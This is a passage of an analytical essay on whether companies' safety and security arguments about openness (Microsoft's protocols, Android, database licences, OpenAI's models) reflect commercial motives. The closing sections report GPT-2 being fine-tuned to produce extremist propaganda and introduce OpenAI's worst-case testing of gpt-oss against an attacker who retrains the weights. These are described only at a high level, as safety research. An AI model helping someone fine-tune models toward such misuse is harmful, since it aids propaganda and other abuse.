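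The Register's *Allchin quizzed on 'secret' MS protocols and APIs* quotes the transcript at length, including two further problems for Allchin. Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, had said in a deposition that the exception was needed only to protect cryptographic keys and their locations. Allchin disagreed, citing the faulty protocol. He also admitted that outsiders had already reverse-engineered a secret part of Microsoft's DRM system. The settlement did not require Microsoft to announce what it was withholding, so rivals would have had trouble checking whether it was using the exception honestly.

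Needham's opinion deserves extra weight because it was a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker's business if people believed it. But Allchin's admission about Message Queuing was one too, since it embarrassed a company that was trying to build a reputation for security. Allchin said it bothered him even to have mentioned it. An unfixed flaw was a good reason for temporary secrecy but not for a wide exception, and it had very little to do with Afghanistan.

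The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected to the argument itself. He told Coffee (2002), in *Allchin Raises the Bar in Arrogance*, that people can discuss the weaknesses of a published design, while attackers break a secret one in private. Coffee added that the Melissa virus had disabled protections in Microsoft Office with a script that used widely published APIs. He blamed a design that gave untrusted code too much power.

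In November 2002, Kollar-Kotelly ordered Microsoft to disclose some APIs and protocols, though far fewer than the states wanted. She believed Microsoft's witnesses about the need for a security exception and included one for disclosures that would compromise particular installations of Microsoft's software. She limited it so that Microsoft could not withhold information "selectively and for its own benefit". She also refused to make the company publish the code of Internet Explorer. She objected that this would help rival operating systems, whereas the case was about how Microsoft had treated software, such as Navigator, that might let programs run on any system. She also found that the states had not shown that publishing the code would help competition.

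### Showing the code to governments

In January 2003, eight months after Allchin testified, Microsoft (2003) announced a Government Security Program that gave national governments controlled access to Windows source code. The first to join were NATO and Russia's Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information (Route Fifty, *Microsoft to let national governments review source code*, 2003). The Russian agency's work included signals intelligence. By September 2004, about 30 governments and organisations had signed, including China (Redmond Channel Partner, *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office*, 2004).

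Microsoft presented the programme as a response to governments' security needs. Bekker (2003), in *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments*, reported a widespread view that its purpose was to stop security-conscious agencies from switching to open source. Both explanations can be true, because being unable to inspect Windows gave governments a good security reason to prefer Linux, and Microsoft stood to benefit commercially from removing that reason.

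The policy only partly contradicted Allchin. Governments looked at the code under an agreement, which is very different from publishing it to every virus writer, and Microsoft excluded countries under American trade embargoes. Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) describes the policy as a modest extension of an existing programme, with the most sensitive code available only at Microsoft's campus. But the policy does undermine the military part of Allchin's argument. Foreign intelligence services are among the attackers that American forces have most reason to fear, and Microsoft was willing to let some of them read the source code. The policy also shows that supervised access was practical, which makes the states' request for a secure inspection site look less reckless.

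Later events gave some support to each side. In February 2004 parts of the source code of Windows NT and Windows 2000 leaked, and within days someone reading the files found a flaw in an older version of Internet Explorer, so secrecy had evidently kept something useful from attackers. But the Slammer and Blaster worms of 2003, which did far more damage, exploited flaws that researchers had found without any leak. In 2008, under pressure from European regulators, Microsoft published about 30,000 pages of documentation on its protocols and APIs. The disaster that Allchin had warned of did not visibly follow, although any harm would be hard to trace to the documentation because attackers seldom disclose how they learned of a flaw.

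In December 2020, after intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign had viewed some of its source code, Microsoft (2020) came close to rejecting the broad version of the argument. It told customers that it did not rely on keeping source code secret and that its security planning assumed attackers already knew the code. Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying this after the breach, just as it had an interest in saying something very different in 2002. The 2020 position is easier to believe because it agrees with a principle cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, and with what Needham had said against the company's interest.

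The narrow claim, that a company should keep quiet about a flaw until it has a fix, has held up well and is now ordinary practice, but the broad claim, that disclosing how Windows communicates would endanger the country, has not held up. That should make an analyst wary of similar arguments about open weights. The analogy has a serious weakness, though, because a developer of open weights cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Microsoft could replace the faulty protocol, after which the secret no longer mattered.

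### Microsoft changes its mind

Microsoft's hostility to open source faded as it found a new way to make money. Its cloud service, Azure, launched in 2010 and rents out computing power, so customers pay Microsoft even if they run Linux. Microsoft began to offer Linux on Azure in 2012. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in February 2014, said that October that Microsoft loved Linux. In 2018 the company bought GitHub, the site where a large share of open-source programmers keep their code, for $7.5 billion. In May 2020 its president, Brad Smith, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Microsoft, and he personally, had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

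Microsoft led the market for desktop operating systems throughout these years, so its rank there cannot explain its change of position on open source, but its source of revenue can. Nadella's arrival may also explain it, although Linux came to Azure while Ballmer was still in charge. The change was selective, since Microsoft kept most of the Windows and Office code closed.

By 2020, Smith's admission did Microsoft almost no harm, so it is weak evidence about who was right in 2001. Ballmer was less apologetic. He told Reuters in 2016 that the threat from Linux had passed and that Microsoft had made a great deal of money by fighting it.

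### What the private memo adds

Ballmer said this 15 years after the campaign. The Halloween memo shows what some people at Microsoft thought before the campaign began, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with what executives said later. In his 2001 speech, Mundie warned that open-source projects were prone to "forking", or splitting into incompatible versions. Valloppillil, a Microsoft analyst, agreed that this had happened to one family of free operating systems but noted that it had not happened to Linux. One reason he gave was the General Public License, the licence Mundie was attacking, which left little financial incentive to create a rival version.

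Valloppillil also saw open code as an advantage in responding to attacks. After someone published an attack called Teardrop, Linux programmers had a working fix in less than 24 hours, and the internet provider UUNET could install it without waiting for a vendor. He suggested that Microsoft give more universities and partners the source code of Windows NT and publish some of its code, perhaps starting with the part that handles internet connections. He noted the difficulty of finding a piece interesting enough to attract outside programmers, but did not raise security as an objection there. One of the colleagues he consulted, identified as "JimAll" and almost certainly Allchin, compared open-source programmers to drivers following the tail lights of the car in front.

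None of this proves that Allchin was insincere in 2002. One engineer wrote the memo. Several destructive worms struck Windows over the next four years, so Allchin could have changed his mind for good reasons.

The memo is more damaging on protocols, because in it Valloppillil recommended extending standard protocols to keep competitors out. After the leak, Ed Muth, a Microsoft marketing manager, told Ricciuti (1998, *Memo angers open source advocates*) that the company extended them to solve problems for customers that the standards left unsolved. That may often have been true, and an outsider who had only Muth's statement could reasonably have assumed that any harm to competitors was a side effect.

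## Android and the companies that changed their open-source licences, 2007 to 2026

Google gave away an operating system, the kind of product that Microsoft had fought in court to protect. In 2005 it bought the small company behind Android, which runs on mobile phones, and in November 2007 it promised to publish Android's source code for anyone to use and change. Google made most of its money from search advertising. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which summarises a competition decision against Google, the company wanted people to keep using its search engine as they moved from desktop computers to phones. A free operating system helped because any manufacturer could afford it, and neither Apple nor Microsoft could then decide alone which search engine phone users would see.

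### Open code with conditions attached

Android started far behind. In 2008 Symbian, the system on most of Nokia's smartphones, had 52.4% of worldwide smartphone sales, BlackBerry's maker had 16.6%, Apple had 8.2% and Android had 0.5% (Gartner, 2010). Android outsold Symbian in the last quarter of 2010, by 32.9 million phones to 31 million (Los Angeles Times, *Google's Android dethrones Nokia's Symbian as world's top smart phone operating system*, 2011), but Symbian still led over the whole year (THE Journal, *Android Climbs to No. 2 Smart Phone Slot*, 2011). The last two rows of the table count phones in use instead of phones sold, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

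| Date | Android's share | Largest rival | What Google was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.5% of smartphones sold | Symbian, 52.4% | Publishing the code, but barring its partners from selling incompatible versions |
| 2009 | 3.9% of smartphones sold | Symbian, 46.9% | The same |
| 2010 | 22.7% of smartphones sold | Symbian, 37.6% | The same |
| July 2018 | About 80% of devices in use | Apple | Tying its apps together and keeping more functions out of the open code |
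| March 2025 | A little over 70% of phones in use, judged by web traffic | Apple | Moving all development out of public view |

Google imposed its main condition on Android manufacturers from the start. If it had valued openness only while it trailed, it would have left manufacturers free at first and imposed conditions later. Andy Rubin, who ran Android, wrote in April 2011 that Google's partners had agreed in 2007 not to "fragment" Android, meaning not to split it into incompatible versions. His post, *I think I'm having a Gene Amdahl moment* (Rubin, 2011), was meant to reassure people that nothing had changed. The European Union's General Court later also found that Google had worked to exclude incompatible versions since Android's inception, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

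Google enforced the condition through linked contracts. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store, Google's app shop, also had to pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Before signing that agreement, it had to sign another promising that every Android-based device it sold, even those without Google apps, would meet Google's compatibility standard. A manufacturer that sold one phone running an incompatible fork of Android could therefore lose the Play Store on all its other phones. The agreements banned anything that might lead to "fragmentation" but did not define the word, according to a passage from the American antitrust case against Google quoted in *Google Antitrust Open* (Mitchell, 2020).

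In 2008 this promise limited manufacturers very little, since few people wanted an Android phone, let alone an altered one. It limited them much more once customers expected the Play Store on every phone. Amazon built a fork called Fire OS and looked for companies to make devices for it. Six of the largest manufacturers refused, telling Amazon that this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The General Court accepted that Fire OS may have failed for other reasons too, but held that the agreements had closed off those manufacturers to Amazon.

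Google also kept more and more of what apps needed out of the open code. The published code covers the basic functions of a phone, but from 2012 Google put many newer ones, such as maps and notifications, into a proprietary package called Google Play Services. This let Google update old phones without waiting for their manufacturers. However, an app written for the package would not work properly on a fork until somebody rewrote the missing parts, and manufacturers could get the package only by signing the contracts. Google did not dispute in court that the gap between the open code and its proprietary interfaces kept growing from 2011 to 2018.

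Google also limited outsiders' access to Android's code. In 2011, a few months after Android passed Symbian, it held back the source of Honeycomb, a version for tablets. Rubin explained that his team was still making Honeycomb's features work on phones, and wrote that "this temporary delay does not represent a change in strategy". The delay was temporary, as he had said, and Google published the code that November along with the next version. In March 2025 Google made a more lasting change and moved all Android development into private. Until then outsiders had been able to watch the development of some components. Google said that keeping the public and private versions in sync wasted its engineers' time, and it still publishes the code of finished releases. Android's market share had been high for a decade by then, so a recent gain in share doesn't explain the timing.

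Google's public statements changed much less than its market share did. In 2011, Rubin said Google was "firmly committed" to an open platform. When the Commission fined Google in July 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied with a post called *Android has created more choice, not less* (Pichai). By then, the same promise of openness meant less, because manufacturers could do less with the open part of Android alone.

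### The fragmentation defence in court

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for tying apps, banning forks, and paying manufacturers and phone networks between 2011 and 2014 not to pre-install a rival search engine on an agreed range of devices. As evidence that pre-installation mattered, it reported that in 2016 more than 95% of searches on Android phones went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. A gap that wide is hard to explain by preference, even if buyers of Windows phones liked Bing more than other people did.

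Google argued that without its rules Android would break into incompatible versions and might not survive. The Commission did not object to compatibility tests for devices that carried Google's apps, only to the ban on selling other devices with an incompatible fork. The General Court found Google's defence largely irrelevant, since compatible phones would have stayed compatible whatever else their makers sold. Google also said that it was protecting its reputation, but the court thought it could have done that by refusing to let forks use the Android name. Google's decision to publish the code inherently allowed rivals to use its work for free. Internal documents showed that Google had designed the rules partly to deprive unapproved versions of a market.

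Google had a reasonable case for a narrow rule but used it to defend a much wider one, as Microsoft had done with its faulty protocol in 2002. The cases differ in that Google argued more about quality than security, and the judges could test its argument against documents outsiders do not normally see.

The appeals took almost eight years. In September 2022 the General Court annulled the part of the decision about exclusive payments. It found that the Commission had overstated how much of the market they covered and had made errors in testing whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them. It upheld the rest and set the fine at €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

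By then Google had rewritten its European contracts. From October 2018 it let manufacturers sell devices running forked versions of Android in Europe alongside devices running its own, and it began to charge a fee per device for its apps. It licensed Search and Chrome separately, for free. It also pays manufacturers to display those two apps prominently, so it now pays for much of what it used to require. In 2024 these payments equalled or exceeded the fees owed by the five manufacturers whose phones make up most of the British Android market, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs* (2025). The manufacturers also received a share of advertising revenue.

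### Developer verification

Android users have always been able to sideload apps, meaning install them from outside Google's store. In August 2025 Google announced on its Android Developers Blog (2025) that it would restrict this by requiring every app on a "certified" device to come from a developer who had registered with Google and proved their identity. In practice, nearly every Android phone sold outside China is certified. Google said that anonymity lets criminals return with a new app when it removes the old one. It had found "over 50 times more malware" from apps sideloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play.

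The argument is plausible, and Brazil's banking federation and the Indonesian and Thai governments, which deal with a lot of phone fraud, welcomed the rule. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Google gave a ratio without the underlying rates. If one Play download in 100,000 were malicious, 50 times that would be one in 2,000, but if it were one in 1,000, 50 times that would be one in 20. Those two situations might call for very different responses. A later Google announcement raised the ratio to 90, according to daily.dev's summary, *Android developer verification*, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The comparison also concerns apps from the internet at large, whereas the rule would cover carefully run independent stores. And Android phones already have a scanner, Play Protect, which is on by default and may check sideloaded apps for malware, as SC Media pointed out.

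The best-known critic is F-Droid, a store for open-source apps that builds many of them from published code. It warned in September 2025 that the rule would end the project in its existing form, because it could not make volunteer developers register and could not register their apps for them. Others worried that some people have good reasons to publish anonymously, and that Google, or a government pressuring it, could block a developer everywhere. Under the old system, a developer could still offer an app elsewhere after Google removed it from its own store.

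Google also has a commercial interest, since it takes a commission on many sales in the Play Store. It announced the rule less than a month after an American appeals court upheld an order, won by the games company Epic, to open Android to rival app stores. The timing looks suspicious but may be a coincidence, since a system on this scale takes much longer than a month to plan. Google also chose to start in countries with serious fraud problems rather than those where courts were forcing it to open up. The rule doesn't require developers to sell through the Play Store or pay it a commission, so Google benefits mostly indirectly, by making things harder for its competitors and learning who they are.

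After the complaints, Google softened the plan considerably. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 20 devices without showing an official identity document or paying a fee, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. Google limited the first phase to seven app stores, including its own and Samsung's. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but people there could still install unregistered apps through a deliberately slow process (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In November Google announced that it would extend the rule worldwide in January 2027. The steps for installing an unverified app include a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec,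 2026) reported that the rule would no longer be limited to particular stores.

The wait is a sensible defence against one kind of fraud, in which a caller pressures a victim into installing an app on the spot, but it is a much smaller restriction than the one Google first said was needed. Either the original rule was broader than safety required, or the final one gives up some safety to satisfy critics. Infection rates from the first four countries, before and after September 2026, would help show which is true, especially if Google let outsiders see how it counted infections.

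Google has used similar arguments elsewhere. In 2026 the Commission ordered it to share search data with rivals and to open Android to other companies' AI assistants. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, complained that Google had lobbied to turn data sharing into a question of "privacy and security". Search histories are sensitive even without names attached, so this concern too is legitimate, although it also serves Google's interests.

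### Four companies that closed their licences

Smaller software companies tightened their terms in the same years for a different reason. A company that gives away a database often makes its money by running it for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Amazon, which rents out computing power, can run the same free code for the same customers, and most open-source licences don't require it to pay the company anything. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects whose owners moved them to licences that are not open source between 2018 and 2024. The four below are among the best known.

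| Company | Date of change | Open licence it dropped | What the new terms prevented | Main rival version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | October 2018 | AGPL | Selling the database as a service, unless the seller published the code of the whole service | Amazon DocumentDB, January 2019 |
| Elastic (search software) | February 2021 | Apache 2.0 | The same, or any hosted service, depending on the licence the user chose | OpenSearch, April 2021 |
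| HashiCorp (Terraform, for managing cloud systems) | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License | Commercial use in competition with HashiCorp | OpenTofu, August 2023 |
| Redis (database) | March 2024 | BSD | Much the same as Elastic's | Valkey, March 2024 |

MongoDB wrote the licence that Elastic and Redis later offered as one of their options. Anyone who sells software under this licence as a service must publish all the code used to run that service, including tools for backup, monitoring and storage. No large cloud company would do that, so the condition in effect bans them from selling the service. HashiCorp's licence explicitly bans competing services, but each version of the code becomes open source after four years.

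None of these licences stopped a determined competitor. Amazon built its own database that responded to the same commands as MongoDB, so it did not need MongoDB's new code. OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey each started from the last openly licensed version of the original company's code, and the company could not revoke that licence. Valkey appeared eight days after Redis changed its licence.

The companies were fairly frank about their motives. Speaking for Redis in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*, Messick complained that Amazon and Google made money from open-source code "without giving much back". He compared Redis's terms to Meta's licence for its Llama models, which he described as open source for everyone except companies like Google and Amazon. Elastic also blamed Amazon, though it titled the announcement of its move away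 from open source "Doubling Down on Open". Redis had promised in 2018 that its database would always keep its open licence.

HashiCorp fits the pattern less well. Its stated complaint was similar, but it was restricting weaker rivals, as Google was. Employees of Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, three much smaller start-ups that sell services around Terraform, wrote about 80% of the lines added to the OpenTofu fork in its first year.

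### What relicensing achieved

The evidence that the new licences brought in money is weak. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and a fourth listed company, Confluent. Revenue kept growing after each change, but where earlier figures were available, growth was not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously and HashiCorp's fell. Four companies are too few to establish much, and MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp were RedMonk's clients. More importantly, nobody knows what would have happened without the changes. Steady growth could mean that the licence made no difference, or that it prevented a decline.

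The effect on outside contributors depended on whether a project had many. Elastic's own staff wrote about 96% of the new lines in its software both in the year before its licence change and in the year after. HashiCorp's figures were similar. Foster found that Redis had 12 regular outside contributors in the year before its licence change, defined as people who had made at least five changes to the software. Together they made 54% of all changes. In the six months after the licence change, Redis had no regular outside contributors. Valkey attracted 29 people from ten organisations in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis.

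Elastic returned to open source in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Each added the AGPL, the licence MongoDB had dropped, as an option. It requires a company that hosts a modified version to publish its modifications, but not the rest of its systems. That is stricter than the licences Elastic and Redis had started with, so neither fully returned to its original terms. Both companies argued that their restrictions on hosting had worked, since Amazon now maintained its own version. Redis's chief executive also admitted that the change had hurt relations with the community. The first claim is probably partly face-saving, but it also makes commercial sense. Once Amazon had its own copy, a ban on hosting the original protected much less revenue, but goodwill was still valuable.

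### Tightening from strength and from weakness

Google tightened its control of Android when it was dominant, while MongoDB, Elastic and Redis tightened their licences because a stronger company was taking their customers. A rule that market leaders restrict access and weaker companies open it would be wrong about those three. The companies' sources of revenue predict their decisions better. Google could afford to give Android away as long as Android phones led people to Google Search, so a fork with another search engine threatened its revenue. The database companies sold a hosted version of the code they gave away, so Amazon's hosted version competed with their main product.

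Revenue source also predicts Amazon's position. Amazon is far larger than any of these companies, yet it supported openness, announcing its fork of Elastic's software under the title "Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch". Amazon charges for the computers that free software runs on, and it keeps much of its own cloud code closed.

Market position may also affect how candid a company can be. Redis could say it changed its licence for money, because a small company that complains about Amazon gets some sympathy. Google could not easily have said it banned forks to protect its search revenue, since that was more or less what the Commission was trying to prove. It talked about compatibility and the user's experience instead. An analyst who relied only on stated reasons would conclude that Redis was more commercially minded than Google.

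## OpenAI's changing case for and against openness, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI has given both commercial and safety reasons for its decisions about openness. Outsiders can compare these reasons with what its founders wrote in private, because many of their emails became public through a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018. Each side had reason to choose emails that helped its case, so the record is far from complete.

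OpenAI became less open over most of this period. Its motive may have been commercial, because it had more to sell, or safety, because its models could do more harm. Most of its decisions fit both explanations, so the more useful evidence comes from before OpenAI had a product, from decisions that went against the trend, and from people who explained themselves when they had little to gain by it.

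| Date | Step | Capability rank | Revenue | Legal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Promise to publish its work | Far behind Google | None; relied on donations | Non-profit |
| January 2016 | Private email expecting less openness | Far behind Google | None | Non-profit |
| February to November 2019 | Staged release of GPT-2 | Near the front in language models, behind Google overall | No product; $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July | Non-profit, with a capped-profit arm from March |
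| June 2020 | GPT-3 available only as a service | Largest language model | First sales of access; Microsoft licence in September | Capped-profit, under the non-profit |
| March 2023 | No technical details of GPT-4 | Leader | Subscriptions, access fees and Microsoft | The same |
| January 2025 | "Wrong side of history" | Ahead by less than before | Mainly subscriptions and access fees | The same |
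| August 2025 | Release of gpt-oss | Still near the top; gpt-oss slightly below its best models | Mainly subscriptions and access fees | The same until October, then a public benefit corporation |

### The founding promise and the private plan

The founders' promise of openness was conditional on safety. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, and the extract in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). In the copy now on OpenAI's website, the phrase ends with "as possible" and omits "safely". The change is odd, since "safely" would help the company defend its later secrecy.

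The condition was probably sincere. Three weeks before the launch, Sam Altman proposed bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But the founders also had a practical use for openness. They were competing for researchers with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, which could pay far more. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". Greg Brockman wanted a message that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire.

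On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI could be "actually very dangerous", and sent him a blog post on the subject. Ilya Sutskever summarised the post's argument for the other founders: if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one.

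Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the whole exchange.

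Sutskever's email supports the view that OpenAI later became secretive for safety reasons, because he linked secrecy to the power of the technology more than four years before OpenAI had a product. The email also gives recruitment as a competitive reason for the early openness, since OpenAI had no customers yet but was competing for staff. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to rebut Musk's lawsuit, it left the words about recruitment out of its main text. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted them and concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That conclusion goes too far, because Altman had told Musk privately in June 2015 that a future in which AI empowered many individuals seemed the safest.

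OpenAI was also willing to admit publicly that its openness might not last. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired. Without mentioning recruitment, he wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

By 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, had made a commercial case against openness. He warned Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its current funding, and that if it kept publishing it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a far larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman. Economic theory predicts that a developer far behind will favour openness, but Karpathy's argument gives a good reason for an exception when the leader has much more computing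 power.

Two months later, OpenAI wrote in a draft of its charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing in future. It was still a non-profit without a product, which seems to support the safety reading, but it had already received Karpathy's argument and was planning to take investors' money. The emails show no sign that either influenced the wording.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, mainly because it worried that people would use the model for disinformation and other malicious purposes. It published a 124-million-parameter version immediately and larger ones over the next nine months, while outside partners studied the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) discusses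 the approach.

According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, many academics complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. OpenAI had no product to protect, but attention could help it attract investors. On 6 March, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had raised its first round of investment and was discussing another worth several billion dollars. GPT-2 is therefore a less clean test than it first appears of whether market position predicts a developer's stated position.

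OpenAI's later conduct is harder to explain commercially. In August, a month after Microsoft announced its investment, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters and said it might change its plan to release the largest version if people used this one maliciously. It released the largest version in November. If OpenAI had been using safety as an excuse to keep its technology private, it would have had more reason to withhold the model once it had a large investor. But other developers had released larger language models since August, so OpenAI gave up less by releasing its model in November than it would have in February.

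When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The finding covered smaller versions of GPT-2 that had been in public use for a few months, so it is weak evidence about the full model.

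Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after they fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on selected texts. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the next size down. OpenAI saw the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Its detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough for the detector to be used on its own.

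Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. This is a plausible reason to be cautious with a fairly harmless model, since it is safer to practice before the danger is serious. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its own model in stages, applauded the intention but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

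### Investors and a first product

OpenAI changed its legal structure while it was still releasing GPT-2. Its founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting computing. In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

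The announcement said that OpenAI would focus on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building a safe artificial general intelligence. In the draft Altman sent Musk five days earlier, the same sentence ended by saying that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim". The published version omitted those words, perhaps only to shorten the sentence, but it gave readers a less commercial picture of OpenAI's plans than the draft had given Musk.

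OpenAI launched its first commercial product in June 2020 (Vanian, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, 2020). Customers could pay to send text to GPT-3 over the internet and get a response, but they could not download the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Amodei wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the team had set out to make it ten times larger than any earlier language model. Even so, in October Altman wrote privately that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars (Internal Tech Emails).

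OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such a large model, so a hosted service would make it more widely available. This is a poor reason for withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have released them and offered the service too. The third was that OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service, which it could not have done after releasing the weights. It reviewed applications before they went live and said it would end access for spam, harassment and deception.

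Both readings fit this decision. GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2 and was also the first model OpenAI could sell. In September, OpenAI licensed it to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The license brought in money without making the model public, so it does little to undermine the safety argument. Stronger evidence against that argument is that OpenAI did not later publish the weights, as it had with GPT-2. OpenAI had said that it felt safer to start with a service and "broaden access over time", but it did so by admitting many more customers.

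In October 2022 Altman emailed the board that OpenAI should soon publish a model roughly as capable as GPT-3, small enough for home computers, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit and is quoted in Willison (2026). Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Making it harder for newcomers to find investors is a competitive aim, though discouraging other releases could be a safety one. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so OpenAI could give away something like it without losing its lead, and a free model would have left a start-up with less to sell. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time.

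### GPT-4 and "the competitive phase"

OpenAI was the clear leader when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details, without ranking them. Sutskever put competition first. He also told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that "many many companies" wanted to build the same thing, and that OpenAI kept its training data secret for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He agreed that opening models to more researchers would help people learn about them.

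A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed cash from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that capability was "still not that high" and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He expected safety to become the main reason for keeping models closed as they improved.

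Sutskever's answer is the best evidence for the commercial reading, because he was OpenAI's chief scientist and the answer was unflattering to the company. He gave it three weeks before Altman urged the US Senate to license powerful models. It also raises the question of why GPT-2, a far weaker model, needed nine months of caution if GPT-4 was not dangerous enough for safety to be the main reason for keeping it closed. Clark's idea of a rehearsal partly explains that caution, as does the fact that people knew less in 2019 about how language models would be misused.

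When Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to be open, his private view had changed less than OpenAI's public one. In 2016 he already expected OpenAI to share less as AI became more powerful, and in 2023 he still gave AI's growing power as the long-term reason for sharing less. The change was that OpenAI now had a commercial reason to close its models, and by his own account the safety reason was not yet the stronger one.

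### DeepSeek and the turn back

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models. Eleven days later, on 31 January, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. He said OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session, Altman said OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

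Brad Smith had used the same phrase about Microsoft and open source in 2020, when Microsoft had little to lose by admitting it. Altman had more to lose, because OpenAI still earned its money from closed models. The timing strongly suggests a commercial motive, since nobody had shown in those 11 days that open weights were safer than people had thought. But Altman had been interested in an open model since at least 2022, so R1 may have prompted him to speak up more than it changed his mind. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers also wanted the flexibility of open models.

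OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had released open-weight models for other tasks, such as speech recognition. The larger one nearly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, on reasoning tests. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models complemented its hosted ones, helped organisations with small budgets and spread "democratic AI rails" made in the United States. Goldman pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) that the company was keeping its most valuable technology secret. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after the open models, but only as a service.

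### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

Before releasing the models, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Testing them only as released would not have been enough, because users could retrain them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars training a released one further.

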